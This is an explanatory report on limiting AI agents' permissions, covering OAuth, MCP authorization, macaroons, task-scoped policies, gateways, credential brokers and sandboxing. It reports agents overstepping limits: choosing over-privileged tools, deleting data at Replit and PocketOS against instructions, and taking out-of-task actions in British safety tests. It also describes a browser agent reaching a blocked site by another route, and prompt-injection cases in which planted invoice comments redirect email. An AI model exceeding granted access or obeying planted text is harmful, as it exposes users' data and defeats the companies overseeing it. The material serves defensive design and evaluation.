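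**The Identity Assertion grant.** Employees often reach dozens of services through one company login. With ordinary OAuth, an employee may have to approve the agent separately at each service, and the company may not know which approvals exist. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) relies on those services' existing trust in the company's login system. The agent's software obtains a statement of the employee's identity from the login system and exchanges it at the other service for an access token. The company can then decide centrally which connections to allow and when to stop allowing them, although tokens already issued may remain valid for a while.

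McGuinness's own draft deals with ambiguous names, which could cause mistakes. Systems often use one field for people, programs and agents, so the same name could refer to different things in different companies. He proposes recording who assigned each agent's name and what kind of entity it is. He leaves the companies involved to decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular user.

### MCP's authorization rules

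Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer functions such as searching invoices. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the rules from the 28 July revision. A server that follows them accepts OAuth tokens and checks every request. However, authorization is optional, so a tool that uses MCP may not check anyone's permission.

The rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program and communicates directly with the agent's software should instead get its credentials from its environment, which in practice may mean a setting or file on the employee's laptop. NIST's warning about static credentials in local files applies to many such setups.

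For web servers, the strictest rules concern a token's audience, which is the server it is meant for. The agent's software must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A server also may not pass the agent's token on to another service, so an invoice tool that needs data from an accounting database must get a separate token for that database. Without these checks, a malicious tool could use the token it received to access the company's mail service.

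This protection depends on the authorization server issuing tokens for a specific audience, and Model Context Protocol (MCP) acknowledges that not every authorization server supports this. The rules also use bearer tokens, so anyone who steals a token can use it at the server it was issued for. In March, the OpenID Foundation reported that MCP extensions for DPoP were still under development.

The agent's software should begin with few permissions and request others as it needs them. When the token lacks scopes that a request needs, the server replies with the missing ones and the software asks for a new token. The software should also ask for the scopes it already had, so that it keeps the access it needs for other operations. This saves the employee from approving the same thing repeatedly, but permissions tend to accumulate during a task. An agent that searched invoices at 10:00 may still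 be able to search them at 11:00, when it only has an email left to send.

If a server does not specify at the start which scope it needs, the software requests every scope on the server's advertised list, or specifies none if there is no list. The designers intend the list to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer puts every permission on it, the software requests full access.

The July revision did not change the basic design. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it requires the agent's software to check which authorization server sent a reply when the reply includes that information. This helps prevent one server from impersonating another. Around the same time, MCP gained Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to Scalekit, this lets a company's login system decide who may use which MCP servers, so employees don't have to consent to each one. It serves a similar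 purpose to the Identity Assertion grant, and it should make managed access easier for employees than pasting a key into a file.

### Credentials that can only become narrower

Every token exchange requires a request to the authorization server, which has to enforce any narrowing of permissions. A macaroon is a credential whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting the server. It carries conditions, called caveats, which can limit the service, operation, time or recipient.

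The mechanism uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The invoice service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, id, and calculates

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

It adds a first caveat, c₁, "read invoices only", and calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). The invoice agent receives id, c₁ and s₁. Before the invoice agent passes the macaroon to the adding agent, it adds c₂, "only these 40 invoices, until 10:02", and calculates s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The adding agent receives both caveats and s₂, but not s₁.

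When the adding agent requests an invoice, the service repeats the calculation from K. If the result is s₂, nobody has changed the caveats, and the service checks that the request satisfies both. The adding agent could add a third caveat in the same way, but to remove c₂ it would need s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. Authority can therefore only shrink as the macaroon moves down the chain, as long as no agent passes on an earlier version.

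This attenuation holds even if someone further down the chain misbehaves. But the service has to understand the caveats, and it cannot enforce one such as "only for the invoice task" if it has no way to test it. A plain macaroon also does not record which agent added each caveat, so a company that wants names in its logs has to add them separately. A macaroon without a caveat that ties it to its holder is still a bearer credential, so a thief could use it to read the 40 invoices until 10:02.

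Researchers have combined these ideas in different ways. South and colleagues' proposal for authenticated delegation links users, agents and permissions through existing login protocols. It would also turn a user's plain-language instructions into access settings that a person can review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a design called AIP that produces a chain of signed tokens, in which each agent carries a limited permission and evidence of where it came from. This would supply the names that a plain macaroon lacks.

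Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects a scope based on the task's meaning and uses cryptographic tokens called macaroons to keep later agents from widening it. The macaroons can prevent an agent assigned to add up 40 invoices from reading any others, but they cannot correct a first step that selected all 12,000.

The SAGA design separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests. A company might let a supplier's agent contact its invoice agent with a question about a payment, but it would still have to authorize each request after that. This matters when agents from different companies interact, because a system that treats permission to make contact as general trust gives the supplier far too much access.

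Revocation becomes complicated when several people delegate to the same agent. Suppose the finance employee and the warehouse manager both let a reporting agent read delivery records, and the finance employee then withdraws her permission. VERA, another design that Zhou and Zhang cover, treats the delegations as a graph and removes only her link, so the agent keeps its access through the manager's independent link. The agent should still be able to read the records, but it should no longer use the manager's permission to carry out the finance employee's task. These designs are still proposals, and a company could not expect its existing services to accept their credentials.

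### Knowing who acted does not settle what the user wanted

Identity checks alone would not stop the poisoned invoice comment. When the tricked agent tries to email a stranger through the mail service, its token names the right employee and the right agent, permits sending mail and has not expired. DPoP would not block the request either, because it proves only that the agent's own software made it.

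Even an agent's name is a less reliable guide to its behavior and access than it seems. Two agents can run the same model but behave differently because they have different instructions, and the OpenID Foundation notes that current identity systems cannot represent this difference. An agent can also change while keeping its name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gained access to email, with no change to its code. The review suggests that such a change should require a new approval.

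Supporters of delegation records can reply that a token may record more than who is acting. Tulshibagwale and colleagues want transaction tokens to specify the purpose of a transaction as narrowly as possible. If the employee's grant permits only one email, sent to the auditor before 11:00, a checkpoint in front of the mail service can compare the stranger's address with the auditor's and block the email without having to detect the prompt injection.

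The records are also useful without such a checkpoint. The OpenID Foundation recommends logging who issued each token, which agent received it, the person behind the request, the scope and any reductions in that scope, the audience, the time limits, and the final decision. With those entries, an investigator could show that the employee had authorized an email to one auditor and that her agent sent the invoices elsewhere, whereas if the agent had used her login, the log would have listed her as the sender.

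This reply works for limits that a program can check, such as a recipient, an amount or a list of invoices, but not for the agent's judgement within those limits. The comment could instead tell the agent to leave that supplier's debt out of the summary. The agent would then read the permitted invoices and write to the permitted auditor, but she would receive a false report, even though the agent was correctly identified and its delegation record was complete.

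## How can an agent's permissions be cut down to the task?

A checkpoint can block an email to a stranger only if somebody has specified that this task needs one email to one auditor. Company roles are rarely that specific. An administrator could create a role for the invoice agent, but it would have to cover every job that employees might give the agent. The agent could read all 12,000 invoices during a task that needs 40. If the administrator fitted the role to today's task instead, the agent would fail tomorrow, when the employee asks which invoices fall due next week.

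*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same problem for a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store their projects in repositories. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A token limited to those would be safe, but the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

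*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports that companies typically give an agent permanent credentials for every tool its role might need. Its author, Noyan, proposes keeping the role as an upper limit, selecting a smaller set of permissions for each task, and forbidding certain combinations.

### Five levels of narrowing

The simplest measure is to hide tools that the task does not need. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks that include planted text meant to hijack the agent. The experiment used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to give an agent running GPT-4o-mini only the functions that each task required. It ran 37 banking and Slack tasks without an attack and 249 cases with one, three times each. Under attack, the tricked model made 2,095 calls to functions it had not been given, and the kernel refused them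 all. But some banking tasks need the payment function, and hiding the other tools does not stop a tricked agent from paying the wrong person.

Software can also check each call an agent makes, so that it permits one email and refuses a second. It can check the call's arguments too, such as the recipient or the amount. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines common agent frameworks and finds that they limit which tools an agent sees but do not, by default, authorize each call. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes OAuth scopes for a similar reason, because permission to make transfers does not specify which transfer the user wanted.

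At the fourth level, a service limits the data it returns, for example by leaving out an invoice's comment field. The fifth level limits the access of sub-agents, to which the main agent hands parts of the job. In the design from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts an upper limit on access for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool results. When the agent delegates, it must state the sub-agent's role, its part of the job and the access it should get, which must stay within the task's limit.

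### The invoice policy

A policy for the invoice task could look like this in plain pseudo-code:

```
allow search_invoices  if days_overdue > 60
allow read_invoice     if the search returned this invoice
allow send_email       if to = the auditor
                       and cc and bcc are empty
                       and the agent has not sent an email yet
refuse everything else
policy expires at 11:00
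```

Suppose the agent makes three calls at 10:05, after its search:

1. It reads invoice 4417, which is 75 days overdue. The search returned this invoice, so the call goes through.
2. It reads invoice 9023, which fell due last week. The software refuses, although the employee could open that invoice herself.
3. It sends the summary to the auditor with a copy to an outside address, as a planted comment told it to. The software refuses because the cc field is not empty.

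Hiding tools would not have stopped the third call, because the task needs `send_email`. Checking only the main recipient would not have caught it either.

The employee could go further and have the invoice service leave out the comments, so that the model never reads the planted one. But a comment may explain that the customer disputes the invoice, which the auditor would want to know.

### Ways to obtain a policy

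An administrator can write such a policy by hand, which is probably the best choice for a nightly job that always does the same thing. Writing one by hand does not work for requests that employees make up as they go. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds that correct policies take expertise to write, and that policies written in advance often do not suit what an agent turns out to need.

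A model can write the policy instead. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes Conseca, a system in which a separate model writes a policy for each request. That model receives only trusted information, such as the user's request and the state of the system, and no web pages or other outside text. Ordinary software then checks the agent's calls against the policy.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a policy that a model writes from the user's request, but revises it as the agent learns more. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one would refuse.

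If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. In the invoice task, the model could replace "the search returned this invoice" with a list of the 40 invoice numbers, and that would take effect at once. If the planted comment led it to add a second recipient, the solver would classify the change as a widening. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

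MiniScope computes permissions from the tool calls an agent submits as its plan. It looks up which OAuth scopes permit those calls, treating a scope that permits more calls as more sensitive, and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. The user then approves any permissions she has not already granted. However, Zhu and colleagues do not try to block unwanted calls within a granted scope, so the third call above could go through once she had granted permission to send mail.

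AC4A bases permissions on how an application organizes its data. A calendar might divide its events by year, month and day, and a permission combines one part of this hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application determines which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If the user has granted access only to June, AC4A refuses a request to read July because subtracting June leaves all of July. The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web browser, where AC4A covers forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them.

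The weak point is the mapping from calls and page elements to data. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining it the most significant practical limitation of their approach, because a mistake can block legitimate access or allow forbidden access. Page elements that match no entry in the mapping stay visible, which departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Websites change without notice, so a redesign could expose data that the mapping used to hide.

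### Attacks stopped and work refused

Only the Progent paper reports attack rates. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which includes banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and on ASB, a second set of simulated attacks with ten scenarios. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. Zhu and colleagues measured the size of MiniScope's permission sets, the delay it caused and how often it would interrupt a user. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet.

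| System | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | task completion maintained; 6% of policy updates needed approval |
| Progent | ASB | fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | task completion maintained |
| MiniScope | synthetic requests for ten real applications | not measured | 1–7% more delay; confirmation rate of 18–60% in a simulation of Gmail use |
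| AC4A | two demonstrations | no rate | no rate |

AC4A blocked the forbidden calls in its demonstrations and allowed them once the user had granted permission. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how often real users would set the right permissions.

Progent's results are impressive, but they are little evidence of the value of user approval. In the main tests, the software automatically accepted every widening of the agent's permissions, a worst case that Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Nobody could reject a bad policy, so the low rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo came from the model writing good ones. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything, already brought successful attacks down to 2.5%.

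The main objection to having a model write policies is that it can be wrong or an attacker can manipulate it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its own policy during an update. It also points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The May 2026 version of Progent addresses the risk of manipulation with the solver's comparison. A manipulated model can still propose a wider policy, but it cannot put one into effect without approval.

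Restricting the policy writer to trusted input, as Conseca does, removes most opportunities for manipulation but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose the smallest sufficient permissions for synthetic requests, proprietary models found the optimal set only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones, but calculating the permissions from known scopes avoids this kind of error altogether.

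Some requests also cannot be understood from trusted input alone. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy can permit only a search for that email. The list then requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to widen because of something the agent read. An attacker could use an email to request wider access in the same way.

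Consent is the best available answer here, provided the user can judge the request, which is a separate problem. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing some changes in advance instead. A user could let the agent follow a manager's task list, but only within a fixed set of actions. This would spare her most of the questions and still prevent the agent from emailing a stranger.

A policy that is too narrow can block actions the task needs, and attack rates do not measure this failure. If the software wrongly refused 1% of the calls a task needed, and these errors were independent, an invoice task with one search, 40 reads and one email would meet at least one refusal about a third of the time. Tests of these systems should therefore count wrongly refused actions and interruptions to users as well as blocked attacks.

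The damage from a wrong refusal depends on what the agent can do next. Progent returns an error message with an explanation of the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. AC4A shows the user which permission was missing so that she can add it. It also has a "YOLO" mode, in which a model grants missing permissions until the call succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say that this mode provides no security beyond a record of what happened.

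### Choosing a plan that needs less access

Even a perfect policy writer can grant too much access if it starts from a bad plan. Suppose the invoice agent could follow either of two plans. In the first, it searches by due date, reads the 40 overdue invoices, adds up the amounts on the company's own computers and emails the auditor. In the second, it exports all 12,000 invoices to an outside spreadsheet service, filters them there and emails the same summary. MiniScope could correctly calculate the smallest set of permissions for the second plan, and that set would still include access to every invoice.

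Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to compare plans before anyone assigns permissions. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach a required quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Suppose the employee's grant covers searching by due date, reading invoices more than 60 days overdue, and sending one email to the auditor. The first plan fits within the grant, but the second also needs access to the other 11,960 invoices and a transfer to the spreadsheet service, which the grant doesn't cover. If the grant had covered both plans, the agent could have compared how much data each exposed, what each cost, and how much of the employee's time each took. If it had covered neither, the agent could have asked her for a specific extension or offered a less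 complete summary.

The condition can be hard to apply because an agent may have to explore the available data before it knows which plans will work. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access while the agent plans. The invoice service, for example, could show it only invoice numbers and due dates at first, then release the amounts once the agent has identified the 40 invoices it needs.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. One plan might read more confidential files, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and neither plan's permissions contain the other's. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope chooses between such sets with a cost model and does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. The company using the agent, rather than the solver, should decide how much a disclosure counts compared with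 a read.

### Elastic least privilege

An agent can compare plans in this way only if it knows how much access each one needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose to show it how much of a budget that access would use. Under their scheme, elastic least privilege, an agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Its owner sets an outer boundary, called the envelope, and the organisation sets a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of permissions for every agent. Borrowed permissions use up the budget, which slowly refills. They end when their time is up, when the agent returns them or when the budget runs out.

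The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w,

where the sum covers all borrowed permissions. The weight w reflects power, and in their example it is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s = 1/(1 − φ) rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, with φ as the fraction of that combination already present. The example forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel through which it can send data out or change things. With one of the three present, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

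Suppose a coding agent that has read public comments must fix a failing build in a public repository. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing read and write access uses 12, because writing to a public repository adds a second element of the forbidden combination. An agent that borrowed both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. An agent that borrowed read access for six minutes and then both for another six would use 93, even though making a second request raised the rate for both from 12 to 14 units a minute.

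These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters. In its attack scenario, a planted instruction led the agent to borrow read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ceiling stopped it from publishing anything. The ceiling worked because the system records which kinds of data a session has touched and keeps that record after the agent returns the permission. The budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, which is less useful against a leak that takes seconds.

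The same ceiling would block the invoice task, because the comments are untrusted, the invoices are sensitive, and the email sends data out. The employee would need an exception for that email, or the invoice service would have to remove all text written by outsiders before the agent saw it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that their ceiling hinders some legitimate work. Here it would at least draw attention to the one step at which the invoices could leave the company.

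### Do agents prefer the less powerful tool?

A policy limits which tools an agent can use, but the agent still chooses among them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

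Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Agents were more likely to use a powerful tool after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Agents were most likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safety check, and least likely to make a change that affected more people or systems than the task required.

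After general safety training that taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at choosing less powerful tools brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%.

The 30% figure therefore describes agents whose first attempts often fail. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked on the first call, and used one too early in 56.6% when the first call to each ordinary tool failed. A company could probably prevent many of these choices by making its ordinary tools more reliable.

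The new study also tested part of the idea behind elastic least privilege. The researchers added a label to each tool that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but they enforced nothing. In a separate condition they gave the agent a written instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. The table gives the share of scenarios that four of the models completed without any powerful tool:

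| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone look better on the original measure, which excludes any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried all three ordinary ones. On that measure, they cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. But with labels, the agent often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. The instruction helped more because it told the agent to retry.

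Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and reported the failure. Stopping there is safe, and in a real system a person could take over, but the employee still has to do the work. A task policy that removed the powerful tools would have prevented every escalation in these scenarios without making any task impossible, although the agent would still have needed to retry after an error.

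## Where should the limits be enforced?

A task policy has no effect until software applies it to the agent's actions. Suppose the invoice agent has finished its summary and, because of a planted comment, is about to email it to the auditor with a copy to a stranger. The request passes through several components on its way to the mail service, and a company could enforce a limit at any of them.

| Place | Information available there | What it can block | What it misses |
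|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | the whole conversation, including the planted comment | nothing, although they make some actions less likely | any request the model makes anyway |
| A check on each tool call, in the software around the model | the tool, its arguments and usually the task | an email to the wrong person | actions that bypass the tool, such as a script that contacts the mail service directly |
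| A gateway, a separate server between agents and tools | calls from many agents, with their tokens | wrong recipients, and totals that several agents exceed together | often the task, and the text that led to the call |
| The operating system or network | files, programs and network addresses | access to private files or unknown servers | the purpose of a permitted connection |
| The mail service itself | the message and the token | anything the token does not permit | often the task, and the user and agents behind the token |

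*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that checks near the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks near the resource. The review recommends combining them. In the email example, both are useful because a tool-call check would catch the stranger's address, and network rules would stop the agent from avoiding that check with its own script.

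Network rules alone don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses the British safety tests in which some agents acted outside their tasks. They took 19 such actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents didn't need to break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in, because they already had the access they used.

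A gateway can apply finer rules. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the gateway should consider whether an instruction came from the user or from something the agent read, how much money is at stake and whether the action is reversible. It can also send a lawful but consequential action to a person for review. But this works only if agents have no other route to their tools. In *Mandato*'s (2026) design, the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, which has to prove its identity to them. The agents and tool servers need no new code, because the company only changes the address that the agents connect to.

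### Why instructions are not access control

Companies often start by writing rules into the model's instructions, such as "email only the auditor". This takes almost no work, and the model can apply such a rule to situations that no programmer foresaw. But the model has to interpret the rule each time, alongside everything else in its context. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both deleted data despite written instructions that should have prevented it.

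Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a small internal test from spring 2026 with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. When only written safety rules restrained the agent, the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft published the figure to introduce its own enforcement software. A stronger model would probably have a lower rate.

A lower rate would not turn an instruction into access control, because an attacker can search for inputs that still get through, as Christodorescu and colleagues warned. A check in ordinary software can also contain mistakes, but it compares the recipient with the auditor's address in the same way whatever the invoice comment contains.

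Instructions help an agent avoid making requests that the software would refuse anyway. They may also be the only practical limit on things like the tone of an email. But a company should not rely on them where it could not tolerate an occasional failure.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers separate deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision, so that a company doesn't have to update every tool when a rule changes. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request and sends it to a policy decision point, which applies the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that this separation lets a security team manage the rules centrally while programmers concentrate on their applications.

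The two components need a common way to communicate. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has produced one, which Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set out. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add context such as the time. The invoice email might produce this exchange, in simplified form:

```
subject:   invoice agent, acting for the finance employee
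action:    send_email, to = auditor, cc = outside address
resource:  summary of overdue invoices
context:   10:20, invoice task

decision:  false
reason:    cc must be empty
```

The enforcement point must then block the email. It could also send one request covering all 40 invoice reads and receive a separate decision on each. If an error prevents one of those decisions, the answer defaults to false. OpenID Foundation members approved the specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions, according to the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The specification deliberately doesn't define the language in which a company writes its rules or how the decision point keeps records, so two products that support AuthZEN can still give different answers about the same email.

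AuthZEN also does not specify when an agent's software must request a decision. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, does this by defining hooks, places where the software must pause and call a separate control component. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, lists hooks for calling a tool, starting a session, writing to memory and creating a sub-agent. The control component receives the tool, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation. It can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which helped to found the standard and sells controls of this kind.

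A company could combine the two standards by having the component behind the hook send an AuthZEN request. But the hook allows five responses, while AuthZEN allows only true or false, with optional details. To have a person approve the email, the decision point could return false with a request for stronger authentication. Modifying the email is riskier. The decision point might return true with a condition that the software remove the copy to the stranger. AuthZEN allows but does not require an enforcement point to reject a decision if it does not understand the condition, so a badly matched pair of products could send the email unchanged.

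The standard reached only version 0.1.0 in May 2026. A hook also gives no protection if the agent's software fails to call it, and a control component built around a language model could itself be manipulated by a planted comment. Buyers should check which standard a product supports, since Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* covers similar ground and has the same abbreviation.

### Credentials the agent never holds

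An agent can easily bypass an enforcement point if it has a token that the mail service accepts directly. A credential broker prevents this by holding the token and using it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a description of the email. The broker checks it against the policy, adds the token, sends the request to the mail service and returns only the result. Because the token never enters the model's context or files, a tricked model cannot reveal it.

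Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that keep reusable credentials from the agent. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions for a plan and passes on the agent's requests without showing the agent a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credential, checks that the requested operation matches the approved one, and carries it out.

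Checking each request matters as much as hiding the token from the agent. A broker that added its token to any request would be a confused deputy, and a tricked agent could use it to email a stranger without ever seeing the token. At PocketOS, a broker would have prevented the deletion of the storage volume if it accepted only requests about web domains, but not if it accepted everything the token permitted.

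Brokers also concentrate risk, because a thief who breaks into one may be able to use every credential it holds. In the Salesloft theft, the thieves similarly obtained tokens for hundreds of companies at once. Bhushan recommends that the broker add short-lived credentials only after the policy check succeeds, which would reduce what a thief could find there.

### Confining MCP servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with all of her privileges, so a tool that looks up addresses on a map could also read her private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines these servers at the operating-system level. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the general abilities it needs, similar to the permissions of an Android app. When the server starts, the user specifies what it may access, such as one folder or one web address. The server then runs in a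 container, an isolated environment where it can reach only those folders and addresses.

Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers by reading their code. They asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results, but about 74% did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 17 acceptances and four rejections, a small sample for such a varied collection. A more informative check compared the automatic manifests with ones the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions were identical in 28 cases. Most of the differences were abilities that the automatic version had left out, so an error would usually stop a tool from working rather than give it too much access.

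They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped all the attacks in eight, stopped some in a ninth, and failed against the other five. One map server secretly replaced the address of Google's service with an attacker's, and the container refused connections to the new address. The container failed against a server for telling the time, whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The transfers went through a permitted service, so the container didn't block them. A tool-call check with a list of approved recipients could have blocked them.

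The container slowed servers only slightly, adding up to about 0.4 seconds at startup and less than a millisecond on average to ordinary operations such as reading a file. Its network rules can allow access to more websites than intended. The software translates each permitted web address into a numerical one at the start, so if several websites share that numerical address, the rule allows access to all of them.

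### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use web pages as a person would, by looking at the page and clicking, typing and scrolling, usually in a browser where the user is already logged in. A check on their tool calls receives only something like "click at position (246, 1023)", rather than a call to a named tool such as `send_email`. That click might open an email or delete it, depending on the page and the size of the window.

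Blocking individual actions does not help much. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent that could not go directly to a forbidden website searched for it and clicked on the result. They instead check the requests the browser sends to websites, because a click that changes something on a site normally has to produce one. For instance, a request to add a login key on GitLab goes to a specific address whichever button the agent clicked.

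Somebody has to list what each request means. Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap and want websites to publish their own. An entry for a shop might identify the request that places an order and the part of the page that shows the total, so that a rule can permit orders up to $50. The browser extension refuses requests to unrelated websites by default, so a tricked agent cannot reach the user's webmail.

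Meng and colleagues tested the extension with 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, with goals such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. They used scripts because existing attacks on browser agents rarely succeeded. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the enforcement does not depend on the model's behavior. But every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still have made the agent post a confidential figure in a permitted comment.

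A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on the length of the sitemap. That adds less than 0.2 seconds a page, which users would hardly notice next to the time a model needs to choose its next click. Writing and maintaining sitemaps is a larger burden. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 of GitLab's functions, and a site's owners would have to update it whenever those functions changed. Where a sitemap has gaps, the user still has to rely on the model. The extension also does not check WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, often in formats that outsiders cannot easily read.

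Websites could avoid much of this by offering agents tools through MCP, with names and arguments that a policy can refer to. Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will do so soon. Until then, a company that has the choice should usually use an agent that calls tools, rather than a browser agent, for sensitive work.

### How a correct policy gets lost

Zhou and Zhang show how an email can reach the wrong person even when every component works properly. A user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, and the structured policy records both limits correctly. The system then has to obtain a token for the mail service, but the only suitable scope is a general permission to send mail. In the invoice case, the mail service would find the token valid and deliver the summary to the stranger, because it never received the limits.

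Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a system has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the tokens and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The condition requires the policy to allow every effect the controls allow. With the general mail token, the controls allow the summary to be sent to the stranger, which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails even though the token is genuine.

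A company can fix this in the token or in a broker. It can limit the token to the approved recipient and text, if the mail service supports limits that detailed. Or it can leave the token broad, give it only to a broker, and have the broker check each email against the approved recipient and summary. The condition applies to all the controls together, so a broad token is acceptable as long as nobody can use it without the narrower check. If the agent finds a copy of that token in an old configuration file, it can bypass the broker, and the condition fails again.

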